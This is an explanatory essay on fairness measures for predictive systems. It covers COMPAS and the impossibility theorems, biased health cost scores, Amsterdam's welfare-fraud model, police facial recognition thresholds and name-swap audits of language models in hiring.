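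In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, the criminal justice researchers Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel then tested the individual scores using ProPublica's records on 5,278 Black and white defendants. Among people with low scores, the police rearrested 29 percent of white defendants and 35 percent of Black defendants. The figures were 53 and 56 percent for medium scores, and 73 and 75 percent for high scores. Once a statistical model took account of age, sex and score, adding race did not significantly improve its predictions. COMPAS also ranked people about equally well in both groups. Among Black defendants, a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 70 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent among white defendants.

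Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had tested these scales on people awaiting trial, though Northpointe had developed them for people on probation. This is a serious complaint about Broward County's use of the program, but it can't explain their disagreement with ProPublica, because Flores and colleagues tested the scales on the same defendants.

Both sides' arithmetic was correct. ProPublica counted how many of the people who did not reoffend had been flagged, while Northpointe counted how many of the flagged people reoffended. A defendant who will never commit another crime has reason to care about ProPublica's figure. Judges have reason to care about Northpointe's, because they see the flag but don't know whether the defendant will reoffend.

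The records contained a mistake that neither side noticed. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had inconsistently treated people assessed after April 1, 2014, who had less than two years to reoffend before the data ended. ProPublica correctly dropped those who had not reoffended, but it kept the 998 who had. Without those 998, the base rates fall to 43 percent for Black defendants and 30 percent for white defendants, and the share of flagged people who reoffended falls to 55 and 49 percent. The false positive rates do not change, since they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rates barely change. The mistake therefore distorted the figures that Northpointe relied on more than ProPublica's own. Most later work uses the uncorrected records, as do the calculations below.

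### Four measures of fairness

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova defined the competing standards exactly in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). In her notation, Y is 1 if a person reoffends and 0 if not, S is the person's score, and R is the person's group, b for Black or w for white. A score above the cutoff c counts as a flag. The expression P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = b) is the share of Black defendants with score s who reoffend.

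Calibration requires each score to go with the same chance of reoffending in both groups. For every score s:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = b) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = w)

Flores and colleagues tested for this. Predictive parity, which Northpointe defended, applies the same idea to everyone above the cutoff:

P(Y = 1 | S > c, R = b) = P(Y = 1 | S > c, R = w)

Error rate balance, the standard behind ProPublica's criticism, requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates:

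P(S > c | Y = 0, R = b) = P(S > c | Y = 0, R = w)

P(S ≤ c | Y = 1, R = b) = P(S ≤ c | Y = 1, R = w)

Statistical parity ignores what people go on to do and requires the program to flag the same share of each group:

P(S > c | R = b) = P(S > c | R = w)

Calibration and predictive parity are easy to confuse, but a score can have one without the other. If most flagged Black defendants scored 10 and most flagged white defendants scored 5, a larger share of the flagged Black defendants would reoffend, even though each score meant the same risk for both groups.

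Chouldechova found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at any cutoff of 4 or higher, but failed error rate balance at every cutoff. It also failed statistical parity, flagging 59 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of white defendants. Chouldechova set statistical parity aside as hard to justify for predicting crime, though better suited to hiring or university admissions.

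### Why the error rates had to differ

A short piece of algebra connects these measures. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Call the false positive rate FPR and the false negative rate FNR. The four cells of the table are then:

| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | N × p × FNR | N × p × (1 − FNR) |
| Do not reoffend | N × (1 − p) × (1 − FPR) | N × (1 − p) × FPR |

Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who reoffend. If PPV is 60 percent, there are 40 wrong flags for every 60 correct ones. In general, the number of wrong flags equals the number of correct flags times (1 − PPV)/PPV. Taking both numbers from the right-hand column gives:

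N × (1 − p) × FPR = N × p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by N × (1 − p) produces Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Predictive parity means that both groups have the same positive predictive value. If their false negative rates are also the same, their false positive rates depend only on their base rates, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate.

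Suppose each group has 1,000 people, with the base rates from the COMPAS records, 51 percent and 39 percent. For illustration, let PPV be 60 percent and the false negative rate 35 percent in both groups. In the group with the higher base rate, 510 people reoffend and the program flags about 332 of them. For PPV to be 60 percent, it must also flag 221 of the 490 people who do not reoffend, which is a false positive rate of 45 percent. In the other group, 390 people reoffend and the program flags about 254 of them, along with 169 of the 610 who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 28 percent.

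| | Illustration, higher base rate | Illustration, lower base rate | COMPAS, Black | COMPAS, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% | 51% | 39% |
| PPV | 60% (chosen) | 60% (chosen) | 63% | 59% |
| False negative rate | 35% (chosen) | 35% (chosen) | 28% | 48% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 28% | 45% | 23% |

The imbalance in the illustration is entirely in false positives, while COMPAS had an imbalance in both kinds of error. The identity holds for any such table, including one from a badly designed program. It shows that COMPAS could not have had equal error rates while a flag meant the same chance of reoffending for both races. But it does not show that the gap in false positive rates had to be as large as 22 points, so a critic can still ask whether a better program would have had a smaller gap.

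The identity also exposes a mistake in ProPublica's reply to Northpointe. The reporters calculated a likelihood ratio, (1 − FNR)/FPR, which measures how much a flag raises the odds that a person will reoffend. It was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica inferred that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores. But in its own table, 59 percent of the white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63 percent of the Black defendants with higher scores. A flag raised the odds less for Black defendants, but they had a higher base rate of reoffending.

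Chouldechova also calculated that if a court added 12 months to every flagged defendant's sentence, the unequal error rates would make Black defendants who would not have reoffended serve about two and a half months more, on average, than their white counterparts. Black defendants' longer criminal records explain only part of this gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

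A developer can choose which measure to give up, but each choice has a drawback. To bring the Black false positive rate down to the white one while keeping PPV the same, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70 percent of Black reoffenders instead of 28 percent. The developer could instead equalise both error rates and let PPV differ, perhaps by using a different cutoff for each race. If every error rate were 35 percent, 66 percent of flagged people would reoffend in the group with the higher base rate and 54 percent in the other. A judge who knew that a flag implied different risks for different races would have a reason to take race into account.

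### The theorem for scores

These results depend on a cutoff, and Flores and colleagues had criticised ProPublica for forcing a graded score into two categories. But the conflict remains when a court uses the full score. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered scores that estimate a probability, such as 0.6 for a 60 percent chance of reoffending, and set three conditions. The first is that scores are calibrated in each group, so that 60 percent of the people with a score of 0.6 do reoffend. The second is that the average score of people who do not reoffend is the same in both groups, and the third is that the average score of people who do reoffend is also the same in both groups. The last two conditions are a version of error rate balance that needs no cutoff.

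They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The proof works by adding up the scores in each group. If ten people have a score of 0.6, their scores add up to 6, and calibration means six of them reoffend. The same is true at every other score, so a group's scores add up to the number of its members who reoffend. Dividing by the size of the group shows that its average score equals its base rate, p.

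Now let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of people who do. Non-reoffenders make up a share 1 − p of the group and reoffenders a share p, so the group's average score is also (1 − p)x + py. Therefore:

(1 − p)x + py = p, which can be rearranged as x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

The balance conditions require both groups to have the same x and the same y. With base rates of 51 and 39 percent, x must equal about 1.04 × (1 − y) and also about 0.64 × (1 − y). Both equations hold only if y is 1 and x is 0. Every reoffender would then have a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

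If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and the conflict disappears. Even a useless score that gives everyone the base rate then meets all three conditions, though a particular program may still fail them.

The proof also shows why statistical parity conflicts with calibration. A calibrated score's average within each group equals that group's base rate, so groups with different base rates must have different average scores. The proof applies however the scores are produced. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it applies equally to human decision-makers, so replacing COMPAS with a judge's own estimates of risk would not remove the conflict.

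Later work extended the result beyond yes-or-no outcomes. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) examines how much people benefit from a scarce resource and finds that measures of equal benefit can also conflict, even though they all seem intended to make the resource equally effective for every group.

### Keeping some of the measures, or all of them roughly

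The equation for x and y allows a partial solution. A developer could keep the scores calibrated and give non-reoffenders in both groups an average score of 0.30. Reoffenders would then average 0.71 in the group with the higher base rate and 0.53 in the other. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues proved in *On Fairness and Calibration* that calibration is compatible with only one constraint on errors, such as equal false positive rates or an equal weighted sum of both error rates, unless prediction is again perfect.

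Their method for meeting the single constraint takes the group for which the score makes fewer harmful errors, picks some of its members at random, and replaces their scores with the group's average. The scores remain calibrated because the average is correct for a random sample. But the change makes predictions worse for one group without improving them for the other, and some people lose an accurate score by chance. Pleiss and colleagues proved that no method can do better unless the developer finds a way to improve the less accurate predictions.

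The researchers tested the method on three datasets. It did little harm when they predicted heart conditions in middle-aged and older adults. When they predicted income, equalising false negatives between men and women widened the gap in false positives. On the COMPAS data, they could not equalise false positives at all. Even if every white defendant had been given the average score for white defendants, those who did not reoffend would still have scored lower on average than Black defendants who did not reoffend. The researchers recommend collecting more data, or more informative data, about the group whose predictions contain more errors.

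Another approach is to accept measures that are only roughly equal. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that people who use these systems rarely need exact equality and might accept a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points. They began with a version of the problem that uses overall accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, in place of PPV. If g is the tolerance and d the gap in base rates, and g is no more than half of d, then the share of all combinations of false positive and false negative rates that meet the requirements is:

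4g/d − 4g²/d²

This comes to 97 percent for a tolerance of 5 points and the 12-point gap in the COMPAS data. But equal accuracy is a weak requirement. COMPAS nearly met it, with 64 percent of its predictions correct for Black defendants and 67 percent for white defendants, and that did not end the dispute.

Bell and colleagues had no such formula for PPV, so they had a computer list the possible combinations, rounded to whole percentages. Over all pairs of base rates, 3,640 combinations satisfied the three measures exactly, and all of these had equal base rates. With a tolerance of 10 points, the number rose to 199,314. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations still worked for groups whose base rates differed by less than 20 points.

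Under a tolerance of 5 percentage points, a tool applied at the COMPAS base rates could have a false positive rate of 25 percent and a false negative rate of 47 percent for the group with the higher base rate. The other group's rates could be 20 and 42 percent. Chouldechova's identity then gives PPVs of 69 and 65 percent, so every gap is 5 points or less. But both kinds of error are more common in the group with the higher base rate. Someone who objected to the original gap might accept this as a large improvement or see it as a smaller version of the same problem.

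Bell and colleagues also looked for solutions in five real datasets, which did not include COMPAS. In a task about commuting times in New York, the base rates were 69 percent for Black people and 49 percent for white people, and they found solutions when the system selected between 5 and 55 percent of everyone. In a task based on a Ukrainian school-leaving exam, the base rates were only 4 percent for female pupils and 11 percent for male pupils, and they found no solution however many pupils the system selected. Both results fit their finding that solutions are most common when base rates are near 50 percent.

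Their search used the real outcomes to choose whom to select, which no developer can do. It therefore showed that a suitable selection of people existed, but not that anyone could have found it in advance. These results don't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who had already proved an approximate version of their theorem, which states that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are close to equal or the predictions are close to perfect. How close they have to be depends on how far short of the three conditions people are willing to let a score fall.

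### When the measured base rates are wrong

All these calculations assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. For COMPAS the outcome was arrest, which is an imperfect measure of crime, as it was for the drug offenses discussed earlier. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes, so some of the people recorded as not reoffending probably did. If police catch a larger share of offenders in one group, the measured gap between the groups' base rates will be larger or smaller than the true gap.

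The earlier illustration shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 people in each group reoffend, but the police catch 85 percent of them in the more heavily policed group and 65 percent in the other. The records will then show 510 and 390 reoffenders, the same base rates as before. Suppose also that the program flags 65 percent of reoffenders, whether or not they are caught. It will flag 390 reoffenders in each group, along with about 163 of the 400 people who do not reoffend in the more heavily policed group and about 33 of the 400 in the other.

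The true false positive rates are therefore 41 and 8 percent, a much wider gap than the 45 and 28 percent in the records. Predictive parity also fails. In the records, 60 percent of flagged people in each group reoffended, but the true figures are 71 and 92 percent. An auditor with only the arrest records would conclude that a flag was equally reliable for both groups, when it was much less reliable for the heavily policed one.

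These detection rates are invented, and the error could also go the other way. If the police caught a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, the true difference in base rates would be larger than the measured one. Flores and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers only arrests. They write that the difference in rearrest rates reflects the behaviour of defendants and of the justice system, but arrest records alone can't show how much comes from each.

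The theorem holds for any outcome, but the defence of COMPAS that relies on it depends on which outcome is used. Northpointe's supporters can say that unequal error rates were unavoidable given the difference in rearrest rates. To say the same about crime, they would need evidence that actual reoffending differed too. If it did not, a program could in principle satisfy every measure at once, but a developer with only arrest records would not know how to build it or check that it worked.

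### Language models

The measures also require a definite group of people, a decision about each of them and an outcome that someone can later check. A bank that uses a language model to predict which borrowers will miss payments has all three, so the identity and the theorem apply to it as they do to COMPAS. But a chatbot that writes a story or edits an email does not flag anyone, and no later event shows whether its answer was a false positive.

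In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024, revised 2025), Anthis, Lum and colleagues argue that making a general-purpose language model fair is intractable even by one of these measures. A county can check a risk score against its own defendants, but a language model has no comparable population. People in many countries use it for many purposes, and its training text is not a list of individuals with known outcomes. The paper cites a proof by Lechner and colleagues that no useful model can be fair for every population to which someone might apply it. A model that passed a test on job applicants in one city could therefore fail the same test elsewhere.

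For the reasons given earlier, a developer also cannot simply delete the sensitive information from the training text. Anthis and colleagues add that information inappropriate for one task may be essential for another. A lender should ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant, and the same model may serve both.

Companies also combine models, and the combination may fail a fairness test even if each model passes by itself. For example, an employer might use one model to summarise job applications and another to rank the summaries. The rankings would then depend on what the first model kept or left out.

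Most tests of language models measure something simpler, such as whether the answers change when a prompt mentions a different race. Anthis and colleagues consider these tests informative but think passing them would not make a model fair by any formal measure. In a test, a model could give identical answers about Black and white applicants and still make more mistakes about one group when an employer used it on real applications.

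Despite their paper's title, Anthis and colleagues do not prove a theorem comparable to those about risk scores. They acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically, that someone may devise a measure better suited to general-purpose systems, and that they have not studied how far a model could partly satisfy the existing measures. Their argument is much stronger against a company's claim that its model is fair in general than against a claim about one model doing one job for a known group of people. They think researchers can and should test the narrower kind of claim, and they want developers to share information about how people use the models so that outsiders can design these tests around real tasks.

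## Studies of prediction and recognition systems in use

The COMPAS records listed arrests but contained no separate measure of crime, so nobody could use them to check how accurately arrests measured crime. Hospital records show both what a patient's treatment cost and how ill the patient was, so researchers can use them to check how accurately cost measures illness.

### A health score that predicted cost

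Many US health systems offer extra care to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are limited, so hospitals use commercial software to choose who gets one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product, using the scores and medical records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at one academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward anyone whose score was in the top 3 percent. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also showed more signs of uncontrolled illness, such as high blood pressure.

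The software did not use race. Its makers had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more. But at the same level of illness, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less because they had less access to care. The score predicted costs accurately and, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) points out, equally well for both races. An auditor who compared predicted with actual spending would have found nothing wrong, even though Black patients were sicker than other patients with the same score.

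To estimate the effect on Black patients, the researchers simulated a fairer list. They replaced the healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used illnesses already in the records, but a working model has to predict them. The researchers therefore also trained three new models on the same data, changing only the label, so any differences in the results must come from the label. When the label was total cost, 14 percent of the patients in the top 3 percent were Black. The share was 21 percent when the label was avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 27 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

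The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same bias, so the problem was unlikely to be peculiar to one hospital. This doesn't show that competing products had the same fault, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) notes that Obermeyer and colleagues warned against assuming so. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer tried predicting a combination of health and cost instead, which cut the excess illness among Black patients with a given score by 84 percent. The new measure may still understate how ill some Black patients are, because a person who rarely sees a doctor has fewer recorded conditions as well as lower bills.

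Later researchers have used the case to study how to catch this error and avoid making it worse. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method that compares how easily a model learns from each group's data. With only 1,024 patients, 3 percent of those available, the method could identify the less biased label, which suggests that a hospital could run such a check before buying a system. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) argues against giving a model every available fact. When the label is flawed, an extra fact can make the model better at predicting the label but worse at predicting what people care about. For example, a patient's distance from a clinic might help predict spending, but living farther away doesn't make the patient healthier.

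Medicine also has formulas that use race openly. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* describes a kidney function formula with an adjustment implying that Black people have healthier kidneys than otherwise similar white people. This could restrict Black patients' access to transplants. In 2020 Congress asked a federal health agency to review algorithms based on race and ethnicity. Removing race may fix the kidney formula, but it would not have fixed the cost score, which never used race.

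### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

The health score's makers seem not to have noticed its bias, but Amsterdam looked for bias in Smart Check, a model it developed from 2021 to help staff decide which welfare applications needed investigation. In June 2025 MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the project. Through a public records request they had obtained several versions of the model and data on its results for real applicants, which few cities have ever released.

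According to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, none of them considered sensitive. It was an "explainable boosting machine", a model that adds up a separate contribution from each fact, so staff can see what raised a score. In testing, it still flagged migrants and men unfairly often. In response, the city reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others.

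In a simple version of reweighting, the developer changes how much each past case counts in training. Suppose the training data contain 500 applications from migrants and 500 from Dutch nationals, and investigators found problems in 200 of the migrants' applications and 100 of the Dutch nationals'. A model trained on these data would rate migrants as twice as risky. To prevent this, the developer counts each problem case among migrants as 0.75 of a case and each one among Dutch nationals as 1.5, and adjusts the weights of the other cases so that both groups still total 500. Problem cases then make up 30 percent of each group in the training data.

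The weights correct an error in the labels if the original rates differed because investigators had searched migrants' files more thoroughly, but they introduce an error if the difference was real. They also don't directly adjust for sex, and changing the influence of thousands of cases can shift the model's errors between men and women in ways the developer did not intend.

The city then tried the revised model on live applications, and the bias reversed so that Smart Check unfairly targeted Dutch nationals and women. This looks like overcorrection from the reweighting, but the people who applied during the pilot may also have differed from those in the old files. Chance could explain part of the reversal too, because a pilot produces fewer investigated cases than years of records. To separate these causes, the city would have had to run the original and reweighted models on the same new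 applications and investigate everyone either model flagged.

The city abandoned the model instead. MIT Technology Review reports that the system proved neither fair nor effective, and the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives September 2023 as the end date. The Rainforest Journalism Fund points out in its summary of the project that earlier reporting on welfare algorithms had mostly covered badly designed ones, which left open whether a careful design would do better. Amsterdam's failure is evidence that careful design isn't enough, though it is one model in one city. Abandoning a model also doesn't guarantee a fair process, because caseworkers still have to choose whom to investigate, and they may have biases that nobody has measured.

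### Face recognition and the match threshold

Face recognition systems judge whether two photographs show the same person, a question with a definite answer. Public concern about their racial bias goes back to *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. The worst program misclassified 34.7 percent of the darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8 percent of the lighter-skinned men.

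Guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them, so those figures do not apply to police searches. In 2019 NIST, the US government's measurement institute, tested 189 identification algorithms on millions of official photographs and found demographic differences in most of them. Many algorithms wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the training photographs were part of the cause.

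NIST's ongoing *FRTE Demographics* divides people into 50 groups by age, sex and region of birth, and compares each algorithm's best and worst false match rates across them. It sets a separate threshold for each algorithm so that, overall, 3 in 100,000 comparisons of similar people produce a false match. This makes the algorithms comparable, but police forces choose their own thresholds, and their choice can greatly change the racial gap.

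The clearest demonstration comes from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which tested the program British police use to search about 19 million custody photographs. Officers submit a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera, and the program scores every stored face for similarity and returns those above a threshold. For the test, 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, posed for photographs. The laboratory hid a picture of each volunteer among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women, and ran 3,513 searches. It then ran 3,914 searches with the volunteer's own picture removed, so any match had to be false.

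| Threshold | True match found | False match, white | False match, Asian | False match, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

According to NIST, such gaps arise because an algorithm's scores for one group are shifted relative to another's. Suppose that the scores for pairs of strangers follow a bell curve in each of two groups, but one curve sits a standard deviation higher. If the threshold is one standard deviation above the lower-scoring group's average, 16 percent of pairs in that group and 50 percent in the higher-scoring group produce false matches. If the threshold is three standard deviations above that average, the figures are 0.13 and 2.3 percent. Raising the threshold therefore shrinks the gap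 from 34 percentage points to about 2 but increases the ratio from about 3 to 17.

In the British test, too, the gap between Black and white people fell as the threshold rose from 0.70 to 0.80, from 39 points to about 5, while the ratio rose from about 4 to more than 100. Someone can therefore stress the bias by quoting the ratio or play it down by quoting the gap, and be correct either way. But the ratio at 0.80 is unreliable because it depends on a tiny number of false matches among white volunteers. The average for Black people also hides a large difference between women and men. At 0.80, the rate was 9.9 percent for Black women and 0.4 percent for Black men.

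At 0.90 the false matches disappeared, but the program found 98 percent of Asian volunteers, 91 percent of white volunteers and 87 percent of Black volunteers. A missed match may help a guilty suspect, but it does harm when police use these searches to identify missing and dead people.

### The dispute over the police threshold

Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports, based on internal documents, that British police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the technology was biased. The chiefs ordered a higher match threshold, which significantly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent, and forces complained that they were losing leads. The chiefs reversed the order a month later.

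Most of the lost leads may have been innocent people, in which case the higher threshold worked as intended. But it may also have discarded many correct matches, because blurred pictures from security cameras get lower scores than the volunteers' clear photographs. The laboratory's test supports the first explanation, since the program lost only about 8 percent of true matches even at 0.90, but the test used good pictures and so can't rule out the second. The police could find out by checking how many of a sample of the lost leads had identified the right person.

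The test also understates the risk of a false match, because a database of 19 million faces offers about a hundred times as many chances of one as a database of 180,000. If every comparison were independent, a false match rate of 0.2 percent per search in the smaller database would become about 19 percent in the larger one. This is only a rough guide, since NIST cautions that some search algorithms do not work as a series of separate comparisons, but a threshold that looks safe in the laboratory may still produce too many false matches in use.

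The public learned of the results in December 2025. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) said that the program favoured or disfavoured some groups only "in a limited set of circumstances", and that trained staff review every match. It did not name the threshold, and the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the reporters. The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had not known of the results either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing", given its regular contact with the police. According to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, ministers had known of the results since October 2024.

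### Why better data helps more with faces

The Home Office has bought a replacement program, made by Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same volunteers' photographs. Over a wide range of thresholds, the program found every true match and returned no false ones, whatever the person's race, sex or age. Differences appeared only outside that range. At a very strict threshold, for example, the program found 95 percent of white volunteers and 92.5 percent of Black volunteers.

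This result fits the exception in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, under which all the measures of fairness can hold together if prediction is perfect. A face recognition program can come close to perfect because the correct answer already exists when the program runs, and a developer can find out what it is. If the program confuses Black women with one another, the developer can collect more photographs of Black women, label them correctly and train it again. A risk score has to predict what someone will do next year, which no amount of data makes certain. And when the label is arrests or costs, training on more data of the same kind makes the model reproduce the same error more precisely.

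Improvements in facial recognition software help only if users install the newer versions. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that British police were searching with version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the company had reached version 5.9. Cognitec says the newer versions have much less bias. In slides that track one developer's falling error rate from 2017 to 2026, NIST lists the use of old algorithms as a risk.

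An accurate program can also have unequal effects if the police use it unequally. The laboratory calculated whose faces the older program would return at a threshold of 0.70 if the police searched for people from each group equally often. Black women made up 37 percent of the top false matches and white men 4 percent. When the laboratory weighted the searches to match arrests in England and Wales, Black women made up 9 percent and white men 29 percent. The program usually confuses people with others of the same race and sex, so whose faces it returns depends largely on whom the police search for. The laboratory concluded that whom the police search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias. Officers also choose whom to scan in the street. In South Wales in 2025, ethnic minorities were 24 percent of the people they chose and about 7 percent of the population, according to Bot Mutiny's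 *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

### Human checks and unknown errors

An institution that uses a biased program usually defends it by saying that staff check its output. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported on how well such checks work. Bot Mutiny, summarising a Guardian article, says that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead and needed further enquiries before anyone acted on it. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action.

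American cases show how badly the check can fail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests after false matches as of March 2026. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant and was held for 11 hours over a carjacking, although security video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Her arrest required mistakes by both the software and the police, so a racial gap in wrongful arrests would not show how much of the gap the algorithm caused. In the health-cost study, the researchers could isolate the cause of the gap they found only because they retrained the model and changed one thing.

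The nine cases are also only those that came to light, and there is no total from which to calculate a rate. British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the custody database by November 2025, but Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match. Records of live face recognition are also incomplete. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, reports that London's Metropolitan Police received 2,077 alerts from live face recognition in 2024–25 and that all but 10 were correct. To tell whether those 10 mistakes fell unequally across racial groups, an auditor would need to know the race of the people who walked past the cameras, which the police do not record.

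For a fraud model, the missing information is how many of the applications it does not flag have problems. Suppose Smart Check had flagged 100 of 1,000 applications and investigators had found problems in 40 of them. The model would have missed a third of all problems if the other 900 applications contained 20 more, and more than four-fifths if they contained 200. The city's records would be the same in both cases, and the share missed could differ by race without anyone noticing.

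The standard solution is to investigate a random sample of the people the model cleared. If staff investigated 90 of the 900, they would expect to find about 2 problems in the first case and 20 in the second. With a larger sample, they could compare racial groups. But financial investigations are intrusive, and to measure the model's bias properly, Amsterdam would have to investigate some people who had done nothing wrong, without any grounds for suspicion. The city built Smart Check partly to protect the rights of such people.

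## Experiments that change only a person's name or stated race

Researchers can test a model for racial bias without investigating innocent people by using a paired audit, in which they give the model two invented files that differ only in a cue to race, usually a name. Social scientists used this method on employers and landlords for decades before anyone applied it to software. In the best-known example, a 2004 hiring experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, using names that Caliskan and colleagues later reused. Applications with names common among white Americans received 50 percent more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts the gap at about 3.2 percentage points.

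Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a much larger experiment in 2022, with about 83,000 applications to 108 big US companies. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) report in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues put the drop at 1.6 points when comparing applications for the same kind of job at the same company.

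### Calculating the gap

Gao and colleagues repeated this design with language models in place of employers. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one candidate at a time, and asked it to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether it would call that person for a phone interview.

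Most pairs reveal nothing about race because both candidates get the same answer. Suppose that both get a callback in a pairs, only the white name gets one in b pairs, and only the Black name gets one in c pairs. With N pairs in total, the callback rates are (a + b)/N for white names and (a + c)/N for Black names. Subtracting one from the other removes a:

gap in percentage points = 100 × (b − c)/N

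For GPT-3.5-turbo, b was 953 and c was 443, so the gap was 100 × 510/24,024, or 2.12 points in favour of white names. To check whether chance could explain this, the researchers used McNemar's test, which treats each differing pair as a coin toss between the two names:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c)

The test statistic is the squared difference between the number of pairs favouring the white name and the number favouring the Black name, divided by their sum. If race made no difference, it would exceed 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time. It is 509²/1,396, or about 186, for GPT-3.5-turbo, and 0.6 for GPT-5.4-mini, which favoured the white name in 871 pairs and the Black name in 904. Because the four pairs for each advertisement are not fully independent, the researchers also recalculated the gaps by resampling whole advertisements, and their main conclusions did not change.

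| Model | Release | Callback rate | Only white name called back | Only Black name called back | Gap in points (positive favours white names) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 |
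| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 46% | 404 | 571 | −0.70 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | 58% | 786 | 881 | −0.40 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
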